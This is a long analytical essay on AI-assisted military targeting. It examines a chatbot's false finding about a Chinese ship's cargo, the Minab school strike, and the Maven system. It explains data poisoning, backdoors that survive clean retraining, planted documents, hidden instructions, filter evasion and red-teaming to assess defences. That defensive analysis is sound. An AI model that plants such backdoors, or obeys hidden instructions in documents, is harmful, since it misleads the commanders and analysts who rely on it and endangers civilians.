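| Step | What the next reader received | What was probably missing |
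|---|---|---|
| The chatbot combined the manifest intelligence, public pages and intercepts | One answer about the cargo | Source labels showing which part came from an intercept, which from a web page and which from neither |
| The analyst accepted the answer | A finding that the ship carried nuclear components | Uncertainty, including what else the cargo could have been |
| AI formatted the finding | A standard intelligence report | Any sign that a machine had produced the content |

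The published accounts directly support only the last row. Officials learned about the chatbot when they looked closely, so the report can't have made its own origin obvious. The other two losses are inferences, because nobody has described the report's wording or references. The report may have listed some sources, but if it had plainly presented the key claim as a chatbot's reading of a manifest, commanders would have had good reason to check the claim before sending up aircraft.

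A report in the standard format used to be some evidence that a trained person had weighed the sources, because writing one took a trained person's time. Software can now produce the same format in seconds from any text, so commanders who trust a report because of its format may be relying on sources that nobody has weighed.

Uncertainty can disappear without anyone writing something plainly false. Suppose a patrol reports "crates, possibly machinery, seen from a distance at dusk" at the grain warehouse. A model summarises this as "crates consistent with missile components". That becomes "missile components reported" in the one-page paper for a superior, and "missile storage site" on the target list. Each writer has only shortened the previous version, but the commander reads a certainty the patrol never expressed.

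### Whether a planted claim could get as far

The officials who stopped the boarding found that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The same check could miss a planted claim. If an enemy had forged the manifest, an official who checked the underlying intelligence would have found a document that supported the report. To catch the forgery, the official would also have had to ask where the manifest came from and who could have altered it.

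The chance that a planted claim leads to a strike extends the earlier formula for planted documents:

P(strike) = P(claim reaches analyst) × P(analyst passes it on) × P(staff nominate the target) × P(commander approves)

Nobody has published estimates for the last three probabilities, but a hypothetical example shows how they depend on the evidence each reviewer sees. Suppose the analyst, the staff and the commander would each catch nine out of ten false claims. If they check different evidence, one false claim in 1,000 gets past all of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the staff and the commander see only the analyst's page, they have little chance of catching a forgery the analyst missed, and the figure rises towards one in ten. Letting later reviewers open the original documents could therefore help more than adding another reviewer.

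Reviewers also need time to trace a claim to its origin. Palantir's technology chief has claimed that one person can now plan a day of 1,000 strikes in four hours, or about 14 seconds each. Nobody could trace a claim in that time, although other people may spend longer on the intelligence behind each target. The ship case allowed more time than most, because intercepting a ship takes hours. Unlike a missile crew, which never sees inside the building it hits, a boarding party would also have seen the cargo for itself, at some risk of a fight with China.

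It isn't clear whether a rule required the late check on the ship or someone made it because they had doubts. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says there is no information on which verification procedures the report went through. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military use different tools, and that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before they use it in operations. One source said the ship was not an isolated case. According to Ynetnews, veteran intelligence officials also worried that younger analysts may trust these tools with too little scrutiny.

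An assessor can trace this path in a real system by working backward from a target that a commander has approved. The assessor first finds the sentence that justifies treating it as a target, then the report that the sentence came from, the passages that the model read, the original documents and the people who collected them. In some cases the trail will stop early, perhaps at a summary with no references. Beyond that point, no reviewer could have told a planted claim from a genuine one.

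### One claim counted three times

In circular reporting, one claim reaches an analyst by several paths, so its repetitions look like independent confirmation. Suppose an enemy officer posts on Telegram that the grain warehouse holds missile parts. A news site copies the post. A dock manager reads the article and mentions it on the phone, and a listening station intercepts the call. The analyst's software retrieves the post, the article and the transcript, and the model writes that social media, press reports and intercepts all indicate missile parts. The summary is accurate, but the article and the call both repeat the officer's post.

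A short calculation shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 warehouses in a region hold weapons, so that the analyst starts with a 5% chance for any one of them. A fairly good source would report weapons at 80% of the military sites and, by mistake, at 20% of the ordinary ones. A report is therefore four times likelier if the site is military, and it multiplies the odds by four:

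odds after the report = odds before the report × 4

The odds start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. One report changes them to 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or 17%. Three independent reports multiply the starting odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which makes them 64 to 19, a probability of 77%.

Multiplying by four each time is correct only if each source learned about the warehouse separately. A news site that copies whatever the officer posts will publish the story whether the warehouse holds missiles or grain, so its article multiplies the odds by one. The same goes for the dock manager's call, so three copies of the claim still give a probability of 17%.

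An analyst or a model that mistakes the copies for independent reports will therefore put the chance that the site is a weapons store at 77%. On this evidence the chance is really 17%, and the site is probably a grain warehouse.

Language models make the mistake easier. A translated or reworded copy doesn't look like a copy, and the Pravda network produces translated copies automatically. A model's own output can also come back as a source. If the report on the Chinese ship had gone into a searchable archive, the next analyst to ask about the ship might have received it as an official document confirming the chatbot's error.

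News coverage of the ship has the same weakness. At least five outlets carried the story, but all were relaying CNN, and readers can't tell whether CNN's four sources saw the events themselves or heard about them from each other. Some details also changed as outlets repeated the story. The false report concerned components linked to a weapons programme, but TechRadar's headline refers to "nuclear arms on board". Homeland Security Newswire reported that the components were going to Iran, although The Straits Times notes that CNN did not specify the ship's destination.

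### When the enemy may control the source

So far the calculation has assumed an honest source who sometimes makes mistakes. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that an adversary controls the source and would plant the report whether or not the warehouse is military.

Out of 1,000 warehouses, the adversary controls the source for 300. All 300 produce a report, and 15 of them are military. Honest sources cover the other 700, and they report 28 of the 35 military sites and 133 of the 665 ordinary ones. Of the 461 reports in total, 43 concern military sites, so the probability that a reported warehouse is military is about 9%, compared with 17% for a source the analyst could trust.

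Agreement between sources is worth much less if one adversary might control them all. If there is a 30% chance that the adversary controls all three sources and a 70% chance that he controls none, three matching reports give only a 10% probability that the claim is true. If he has a separate 30% chance of controlling each source, the probability is 28%. Both are far below the 77% calculated for sources he doesn't control.

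An enemy may also choose which sites to report. If he wants his opponent to bomb an innocent building, he has no reason to draw attention to his real missile stores. If he plants the report only when the warehouse is harmless, one report raises the analyst's probability that it holds missiles from 5% to only about 6%.

These inputs are invented, and the results change with them. For example, the 9% would be lower if honest sources seldom reported anything, because planted reports would then make up more of the total. An analyst will rarely know the true figures for a source, but the calculation is still useful for deciding what to investigate. Finding out whether three reports share an origin can change the result from 77% to 17%, while collecting a fourth copy shouldn't change it.

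### The school at Minab

Nobody died in the ship case. The best-documented candidate for a lethal case is the strike on a school in Minab by two US cruise missiles on the first day of the war. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication cites information that at least 168 people died.

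There is strong evidence that the target data were wrong. The US military had listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which it had once been. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes, but the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

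The repeated reviews may have been a form of circular reporting. If each reviewer mainly consulted the existing entry, several reviews would have been little better than one.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays Bloomberg's interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials about how the wrong entry led to the strike. The site went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day of the war. Some staff at Central Command expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since reportedly added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

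People might also have caught the error. Central Command had reduced its team of civilian-harm specialists from ten to one, and no specialist reviewed the site before the strike, nor was such a review mandatory. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone used the military's optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

The evidence doesn't establish that a language model contributed. Claude was running inside Maven at the time. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder adds that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets that day, so the school may well have been among its suggestions, but that is not among the reported findings. Maven also contains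 other kinds of AI, and the officials who said that colleagues relied on it too heavily did not single out the language model. An ordinary database search would also have returned the wrong entry.

Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied Maven with stale data. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since some people failed to update the record and others assumed that software would notice. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly cautions that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Retired US general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

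The Pentagon has not published its findings, which might settle some of this. CNN reported in July that the military had delayed an intelligence review related to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that the main investigation had been effectively complete for several months. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections. The UN mission has published its report and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, partly because US forces had not done enough to verify the target.

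The press accounts may be less independent than they look. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times with the findings about the databases, but also says that the Defense Intelligence Agency was replying to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg may therefore have published the same investigation.

### Outdated records and manipulated ones

An outdated record was once true, while a manipulated record was false from the start or became false when someone altered it to mislead. Investigators can often tell them apart by comparing the record with evidence from the date it was created and checking who has changed it since.

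The entry for Minab looks outdated. The school stands on land that was once part of the military compound, so the original classification was probably correct. The reported findings describe a failure to update the classification and mention no forged document or altered file.

According to a New York Times report cited by NDTV, the satellite pictures that officials worked from were seven years old and had no school in them. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because it would date the pictures to about 2019, a year after the commercial image that shows a football pitch. Officials may have misread their pictures, or one of the dates may be wrong, but neither possibility suggests enemy tampering.

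Minab is therefore not a case of planted text leading to civilian deaths. Bad data may have led to those deaths through a system that used a language model, but that depends on what the model did, which remains unknown. The findings also do not apply to Gaza or Ukraine, where armed forces have used AI in targeting too. Strikes there would need separate investigations.

The false entry at Minab lasted about nine years after public satellite images first contradicted it, and nearly seven after an analyst's written note did. A forger would try to choose a site where no such evidence existed. Because the target database relies on manual entry, his document would also have to persuade someone to create or change a record. If it did, his claim would go through the same kind of review that missed the error at Minab.

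The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that planted text has never caused a wrongful strike. Almost eight months after Minab, despite satellite images and letters from more than 160 members of Congress, the Pentagon had not published its findings. A strike that killed four workers at a grain warehouse would get far less attention. If the system had not saved the passages the model read, an investigator might find only a summary with one wrong sentence, and would probably blame the analyst or the model.

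## Choosing defences and knowing what tests can show

The Pentagon buys its language models from companies that trained them on text no one in the military chose. Buyers can ask how a developer cleaned that text, but they usually can't clean it themselves. They have far more control over which documents the finished model reads, what actions its output can trigger and what records the system keeps. Planting a document is also an easier way to mislead a model about one target than poisoning its training data, so military buyers should probably put most of their effort into these controls. Hershkovitz argues that no single defence reliably prevents poisoning, and advises organisations to assume that some of it will get through.

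### Before training

A developer's filters mostly judge the form of a page, such as its length, language, repetition and style, so a fluent falsehood passes easily. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily, using output from Poison Fountain. This service is for website owners who object to AI companies taking their content. When an AI crawler visits a participating site, the service sends it freshly generated text or code with deliberate errors.

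The researchers collected 2,000 of these responses in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. About two-thirds contained a false fact, broken logic or a misused software function. They then ran the code through the published filters for StarCoder2, a code-writing model. The filters passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code from the public site GitHub. Filtering barely reduced the share of code samples with errors, from 66.5% to 65.2%.

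For text, the result depended on the filter. The table shows the share of documents that passed the filters of three public training corpora.

| Text | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The DCLM filters look like a success until one reads the bottom row. They removed nearly all the poison and nearly all the genuine manuals too. Most of the poisoned text that the filters caught fell foul of one rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter, and that rule removed an even larger share of the real documentation. A developer who wants a model that understands equipment manuals can't afford to filter this strictly. (The unfiltered pages did badly mainly because only 28% were in English.)

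Filtering out statistically odd text doesn't help much either, because Poison Fountain's prose was easier to predict than ordinary web text, so such a filter would be more likely to keep the poison. The researchers also asked six language models to find the errors, using the same instructions as the human checkers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. The humans' agreement with each other was 0.92 on a similar scale, but people can't check a trillion words by hand.

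The study didn't train a model on any of this text, so it shows only that the poison gets through, not how much harm it does. The researchers also found very little poison in real web data. They searched two of the crawls behind FineWeb, which supplied more than 443 million documents, and found one page from a tool built to trap AI crawlers.

Removing duplicates works against an attacker who reuses the same text. One blogger's crawler trap reused its pages, and deduplication cut 179 archived copies to 55. It removed only 16 of 525 archived copies from two other tools, one of which writes different text for each address and the other for each visit. Deduplication would remove most copies of an article that a propaganda network pastes on many sites, but not if the network had a language model reword each one. Some developers already rewrite web pages before training. This destroys planted gibberish,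 but Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of planted false claims survived it.

Graf and colleagues propose three other measures, none of which they tested. A developer could strip out reader comments, filter them separately from the rest of the page, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. The first two would block poisoning through comments, but they would also remove a good deal of useful discussion and would do nothing about a site that the enemy runs.

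Their last proposal is to compare crawls of the same page over time and treat newly added comments as riskier. The same idea should work well against a false Wikipedia edit timed for a snapshot, because the edit appears in one snapshot and is usually gone by the next. It works less well against a patient enemy, who can post a comment and leave it up for a year. It also treats honest comments as riskier when they first appear.

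### Records of where data came from

The main official guidance on these measures is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued that May with the FBI, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists owners of national security systems among its intended readers.

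The guidance recommends that organisations log the source of each piece of data and every later change to it, in a ledger that nobody can edit undetected. Each file should have a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Checking hashes stops the attack through lapsed web addresses, because a replacement image won't match the original's hash. It doesn't stop a page that was already false when the crawler first collected it. The guidance acknowledges that ordinary crawled pages have no trusted original to compare with, and it calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor".

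For a buyer of a finished model, the guidance recommends a formal certificate that the training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak promise, since a developer who never looked for poison could sign it honestly. Test results for the developer's filters, which the guidance also suggests requesting, would be more useful. OWASP recommends a bill of materials for each model, listing its data and components. If someone later exposes a source as lying, the buyer can use this list to find out which models were trained on it, although the list can't be used to detect the lie in the first place.

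Some of the guidance is now outdated. It suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data, but Souly and colleagues found later that year that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor regardless of how much clean text was in the training data. It also suggests relying on consensus, such as accepting an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. If a developer applied that rule to news, the Pravda network could create the consensus by itself with its roughly 150 domains.

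### After training

More post-training on clean data is the easiest repair, and it sometimes works. It cut the preference that Graf and colleagues planted from 19.0 points to 2.6 in their largest model. But the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted as factual prose still worked well after several rounds of such training. A developer who knows the false claim can train directly against it, so a military buyer has more reason to worry about claims that nobody has noticed.

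Searching for a backdoor by trial and error is impractical. If a model recognises 100,000 different word fragments, there are 10^15 possible three-fragment triggers, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 32 years. Another method starts from a bad output and works backwards to the inputs that would produce it. This suits backdoors that produce gibberish or a destructive command, because a searcher can recognise those outputs as bad. It is less suited to a false report such as "the warehouse holds missile parts", which looks like a normal answer. Nor can a search for triggers detect belief manipulation, which doesn't use one.

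Hershkovitz warns that audits of finished models are expensive and may miss small distortions in important places. He also thinks methods for removing poison from a model's weights are immature. No published study has poisoned the pretraining of a frontier model, so nobody can say what share of backdoors planted that way a search would find.

The buyer can also replace the model. This removes any poison found only in that model's training data, but the replacement was probably trained on many of the same web pages. Switching can also take a long time. The Pentagon needed about seven months to stop using Claude, which it had banned for reasons unrelated to poisoning. An army that found a backdoor during a war would want to switch faster, so it would need a second model already installed and tested. The buyer also has to repeat every test of the old model's behaviour on the new one.

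### While the model is in use

An approved source list restricts retrieval to publishers that the operator has vetted. It keeps out a website that someone created last week, but it can't keep out intercepted messages and captured files, which an intelligence service collects because the enemy wrote them. The list can also reduce coverage, since the only local reporting on an obscure town may come from sites that no one has vetted.

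A list of banned sites offers limited protection. In the large Latvian study of election questions, blocking every Pravda domain would have removed only about 1% of the citations of hostile sources. Blocking Russia's foreign ministry as well would have removed many more, but analysts need to know what the ministry says. Labelling each passage with its publisher serves them better, so that neither the model nor the reader treats a Russian press release as an independent report.

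Signing documents guards against impersonation. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The NSA guidance recommends that the author sign the original and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. An enemy would then have to steal a key to forge a correction from headquarters. However, keys would have to be issued and protected across every unit and ally, and decades of older files are unsigned.

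A signature shows who vouched for a document and that nobody has changed it since. If a patrol misread the crates in the warehouse, its signed report is still wrong. An authentic signature on the database entry for Minab would have stayed valid long after the building became a school. For that kind of error, an expiry date that forces someone to recheck the site would help more than a signature.

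A designer can stop hidden instructions from causing actions by splitting the system in two. One model reads the untrusted document and can only fill in fixed fields, such as place, date and object seen. A separate program, which never receives the document's wording, determines what happens next. An order hidden in a captured file then can't delete a record or add a building to the target list, because the model that reads the file has no way to do either. Less drastic barriers also help, as the input probes and action filter did in Anthropic's browser test.

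Neither design helps if the false information fits the form. If a forged inspection report lists the contents as "missile parts", the program will accept it. Fixed fields can also leave out important details, such as the patrol's remark that it saw the crates from a distance at dusk. The form therefore needs fields for who made the observation, how, and how sure they were.

### Citations that someone opens

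The most useful defence for a strike decision may be to link every claim in a summary to the passage behind it. A claim that came from poisoned weights or the model's own error has no supporting passage. Software can check that a quotation appears in the cited file, but a person has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. In the case of the Chinese ship, opening the manifest would probably have resolved the matter before any aircraft took off.

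A forged manifest would pass that check, so the reader also has to check how the document reached the archive and whether the other citations derive from it. Software can speed this up by showing the collection record beside the text and grouping passages that share an origin.

Checking takes time, though less than commanders might fear. If an analyst needs five minutes to open and judge the document a target most depends on, checking 1,000 targets a day would take 83 hours, or about eleven people working eight-hour shifts. That is a small fraction of the 2,000 analysts who, according to Money.bg, once did this work, but more than half of the 20 or so who reportedly do it now. An army that turns all the time it saves into staff cuts will not have enough people to do the checking.

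The system should also save every passage that the model read for each answer, so that staff can trace a false claim later.

### What 3,000 clean tests allow

A supplier may report that its model answered thousands of test questions without a single false claim. How much this proves can be worked out in a few lines. Suppose the model fails on a share p of questions, and a tester asks n questions picked at random. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is

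(1 − p)^n

The tester wants to know how large p could be without making such a clean result surprising. The usual convention is to take the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

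Retired Admiral Mark Montgomery described roughly one thousand potential targets a day to CBS News. At that volume, a failure rate within the bound could mean a failure every day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures permitted at 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |
| 1.1 million | 0.00027% | 1 a year |

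A failure here produces a false claim about a target, which someone may still catch. But Montgomery also said the military was striking the majority of the targets it processed, so reviewers weren't rejecting most of what reached them.

The last row has too many answers for people to mark. At five minutes each, 1.1 million answers would take one person about 45 years of full-time work. A supplier will therefore want a language model to do the marking, but models and human checkers agreed poorly on Poison Fountain's errors, so the model's marking may be unreliable. If it notices only half of the false answers, the upper bound on their true rate doubles, and the bound from 3,000 apparently clean trials is 0.2%.

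The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes one question about each of 60 sites and words it 50 different ways, he has 3,000 questions, but they may be little more informative than the original 60, for which the bound is 5%. Assessors should check how many different places, sources and languages a test covered before they look at the total number of questions.

### Inputs that an enemy chooses

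The calculation assumes that the questions and documents encountered in use resemble those in the test. For ordinary errors, a tester can roughly meet this assumption by sampling from past work, but an adversary looks for inputs the tester left out.

For example, in the audit of chatbots by Alyukov and colleagues, none of Copilot's 24 answers to the broad questions cited a Pravda site. If those answers were treated as random trials, the upper bound on the citation rate would be about 12%, yet Copilot cited the network in half of its answers on obscure claims.

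Backdoors are the extreme case of a flaw that ordinary tests can miss. The poisoned agents in the experiment by Hu and colleagues almost never misbehaved without the trigger, so a buyer could have run many ordinary tests without finding the backdoor. The results would have been accurate for ordinary inputs but would not have shown how the agents behaved when the attacker used the trigger.

A simple formula shows how little the random test constrains an enemy. Let q be the share of cases that he manages to tamper with, a his success rate in those cases, and p the failure rate in all the others:

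overall failure rate = (1 − q) × p + q × a

The random test puts a bound only on p. Suppose p is zero, but the enemy chooses five of the day's 1,000 targets and gets forgeries into their files. If the model repeats nine out of ten of the forgeries, q × a is 0.005 × 0.9, or 0.45%. A system that had just passed all 3,000 tests would then make four or five false claims a day.

### Testing with an opponent

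Better evidence comes from testers who try to make the system fail. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme for this called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). According to DARPA's *SABER* page, the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack military AI systems in field exercises.

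SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan of about two years, with four months of preparation, nine months of exercises against unmanned ground vehicles, a similar round against drones and a final stage for writing up the lessons. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, says that testers have concentrated too much on the model and should attack the whole pipeline, including sensors and data links. His point also applies to a system like Maven, where the archive may be the enemy's easiest route of attack.

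DARPA's award notice *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a $3.9 million contract with the defence company BAE Systems on 1 February 2026. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year award of $4 million on 4 May, so the work should run into 2028. No results from the exercises appear to be public yet.

DARPA's SABER programme won't settle whether the language models inside Maven are safe, because it covers smaller models that classify what a sensor detects. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told a would-be contractor that no language models were in scope. It also said it was "not interested in defense" under this programme, though the red team will share what it learns with the people who run the systems. Contractors need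 DARPA's approval before they publish anything, so outsiders may never see the failure rates.

The method is still worth copying. SABER's testers will attack poisoned data pipelines with different amounts of inside knowledge, from full access to almost none, and a buyer of a language model could ask for the same. If a red team with full access fails for months, that is much better evidence than a clean random test, although it depends on how good the team is. As with injection tests, the buyer should ask how many scenarios the team eventually broke and how long it spent on each.

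The buyer can also measure how well the searchers find backdoors. One group plants harmless backdoors in some copies of a model, leaves other copies clean, and gives them all to a second group without saying which are which. If the second group finds all 30 planted backdoors, the 3/n rule puts its miss rate below about 10% for backdoors of that type. An enemy may use a different type, but this limited estimate would still be more useful than having none.

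Testers can sometimes confirm that a model cannot take a particular action without testing it on sample documents. If the model that reads documents has no permission to change the target list, an engineer can confirm this by inspecting the software. Barring a flaw in that software, no document an enemy writes can then make the model change the list. But inspecting the software cannot show that a report about a warehouse is accurate.

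Test results also go out of date. The NSA guidance calls for fresh verification whenever new data or user feedback goes into a model, and an archive that takes in millions of pages a day changes constantly. The guidance also suggests that a sudden change in performance points to an attack, while a slow decline is more likely to be ordinary ageing. An enemy who slants the answers about one warehouse would cause neither. An operator has a better chance of catching him by picking 100 real targets at random each day and tracing each one back to its original documents. That would give 3,000 trials a month under real conditions, including whatever the enemy is doing, although some of the answers would come too late for the people at the target.

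None of this tests the staff, who are supposed to catch what the software misses. Hershkovitz recommends exercises that show how analysts and decision-makers behave when a model's output is plausible but unreliable. An army could put harmless forgeries about invented sites into an exercise archive, tell none of the participants, and record how far each claim is passed along before someone stops it. A few hundred of these trials would give the first real estimates of how often analysts pass on a planted claim, how often the staff turn it into a target, and how often commanders approve it.

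## Deciding whether a model is fit for a lethal role

No test can rule out every backdoor or forgery, so a military buyer has to decide what work to give a model without knowing everything that might be wrong with it. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that armed forces may have to keep commercial models out of intelligence, surveillance and targeting altogether.

### The traceability argument

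Part of their paper concerns personal data, which commercial models absorb in training and which an enemy could use to pick out individuals. The part about tampering has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A military or safety-critical system needs traceability, a documented record of where every component came from, so that its users know nobody has compromised it.
2. Commercial models don't have this record. Their developers train them on web pages by unknown authors and pay large numbers of people to write and rate sample answers, any of whom could be careless or hostile.
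3. Developers can't reliably remove the weaknesses that result.
4. Armed forces may therefore need to separate their systems from commercial models.

Khlaaf and colleagues recommend that governments assess whether military-only models would be more accurate and more secure. Citing their paper as proof that commercial models are unfit overstates its findings.

A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams that write software with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must also treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any change to a safety-critical function. The instruction doesn't cover intelligence, so models used to draft target files may be less well documented than those used to write software.

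One objection is that a language model in intelligence work is more like a human source than a component such as a missile valve. Armies don't trace everything that shaped an informant's opinions. They grade him on how often he has been right and whether anyone else confirms what he says, and they could grade a model the same way. A backdoored model would earn a good grade because it answers correctly until the trigger appears, but a double agent also earns one by telling the truth until a lie is useful. Intelligence services cope with double agents by not relying on any one source. The objection therefore holds only if the system requires independent evidence before anyone acts on the model's answer.

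Commercial models still lack traceability because the Pentagon's suppliers don't publish full records of their training data. OLMo's developers publish theirs, but a list of web pages doesn't identify who wrote the pages. Full traceability is probably impossible for any model trained on the open web, whoever owns it.

The evidence that these weaknesses can't be removed is stronger for some attacks than for others. In 2024, Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that attackers could always construct attacks that work on every existing model. Hidden instructions have become much less effective since then, although persistent attackers still sometimes succeed. The claim is better supported for backdoors than it was in 2024, because Hu and colleagues planted one that survived several rounds of clean post-training. Forged documents can mislead a model however well its developer documented the training data.

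Even if all three premises are true, a buyer should reject a commercial model only if using another model, or none, would do the job better.

### What the staff would do without it

Enemies and accidents have always misled human analysts. In August 2021, a US team using live video and no language model followed a man's car around Kabul for about eight hours, mistook his water containers for explosives, and launched a drone strike that killed ten civilians, including seven children. At Minab, people kept a school listed as a military site for years after an analyst had recorded the change. A model that searched both the analyst's notes and the target database might have found the contradiction.

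A list of ways a model can fail is not enough to show that it is unfit. An assessor could directly compare work done with and without the model by giving two teams the same old cases, with harmless forgeries added, and letting only one team use it. The assessor would then count the false claims each team passed on and the real targets each missed. No such trial appears to be public.

A comparison of targeting with and without a model has to cover the number of errors as well as the error rate. Suppose a staff without a model nominates 100 targets a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes two mistakes. With a model it nominates 1,000 and gets 0.5% wrong, which makes five. The error rate has fallen by three-quarters, but the list contains more than twice as many innocent sites. Someone who favours the faster system can reply that the list also contains 995 real targets instead of 98, and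 that hitting them may end the war sooner. Whether it would depends on the war, and testing the model can't settle it.

Civilians also die when intelligence is slow or poor. A mobile launcher may fire at a city before a slow staff finds it, and a commander who knows little about a building may use a larger bomb than he needs. Former Pentagon officials told CBS News that AI can help the military test scenarios to find ways to minimise casualties. Defense Secretary Hegseth went further in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

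He gave no figures for either risk, and the balance must vary from one target to another. Speed matters much more against a launcher that will move within the hour than against a warehouse, which will still be there after a drone has had time to look at it. Retired Admiral Mark Montgomery, who described the pace of the Iran campaign to CBS News, also said the United States could fight a war without AI, though it would be "less desirable".

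Another reply is that models are unreliable but can be used with safeguards around them. Engineers routinely build dependable systems from undependable parts, usually by making sure that no single failure can cause harm. This works for actions, such as changing a target list, but a person still has to judge whether a statement in a summary is true.

### One error in every office

Unlike a deceived analyst, a poisoned model may cause the same mistake in every office that uses it. Suppose 100 analysts each have a separate 1% chance of wrongly believing that a warehouse holds missile parts. On average, one of them is wrong, and the others can correct him. If all 100 instead rely on the same model, and there is a 1% chance that poisoned data gave it the false belief, the average is still one wrong analyst. But there is a 99% chance that nobody is wrong and a 1% chance that everybody is, which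 leaves no colleague to correct the mistake. A test that reports only the average error rate gives the same result in both cases.

Human errors aren't fully independent either. The people who reviewed the Minab entry may all have relied on the same database. A shared flaw is also easier to repair once someone finds it, because replacing the model removes it from every office at once. Planting a belief about one obscure building through training data has less evidence behind it than any other kind of poisoning. Shared error is a more serious danger with backdoors and broad slants, such as a tendency to read one militia's movements as hostile.

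Users can't question the sources of what a model learned in training. A commander can ask an analyst how he knows something, and an officer can go back to an informant. A model will also explain its answer when asked, but it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation may have little to do with what caused the answer. Retrieval with citations solves much of this problem, since the reader can open the cited document. A sensible minimum rule for a military buyer is that no claim in a target file may rest on the model's weights alone.

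### Models trained only for the military

In 2024, Jennifer Swanson, then the Army's software acquisition chief, said that any commercial language model that learns from the internet "is poisoned today". She meant that these models absorb misinformation, whether or not an enemy planted it. Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* reports that she wanted to train a model on verified military data inside a secure network instead. She thought this would fix the problem for chatbots, but she worried more about the other kinds of AI that soldiers would use to make decisions in battle. The Army had asked roughly a hundred companies how to build and update those systems securely, and she said hardly anybody had an answer.

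A model trained from scratch on military text would avoid poisoned web pages, lapsed domains and reader comments, but enough text would be hard to find. At 500 tokens a page, Maven's 6 million pages a day come to 3 billion tokens, or about 1.1 trillion a year. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion, so a year of Maven's entire intake would supply roughly 7% of that. Much of it would be enemy messages or repeated reports that nobody has verified. A model trained only on the verified part would be much less capable, and might well make more mistakes overall, even if fewer came from planted text.

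The idea is more practical for narrow jobs. A model that only translates Persian military messages needs far less training text, and linguists could check a good share of it. Khlaaf and colleagues also point out that models built for one military purpose can do that job better than general ones.

Companies also sell military versions of their commercial models. A developer makes one by further training an existing model, so it keeps whatever that model learned from web pretraining. The Pentagon's plan to let companies train models on classified data would produce models of this kind.

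Separation protects against web poisoning but does little about planted documents, because both types of military model still read documents from outside. An enemy who leaves a forged logbook in an abandoned headquarters doesn't need to know who trained the model that will summarise it. Insiders with clearances also remain a risk. Khlaaf and colleagues accept that military-only models would still be inaccurate and could leak their training data to someone who studied their answers.

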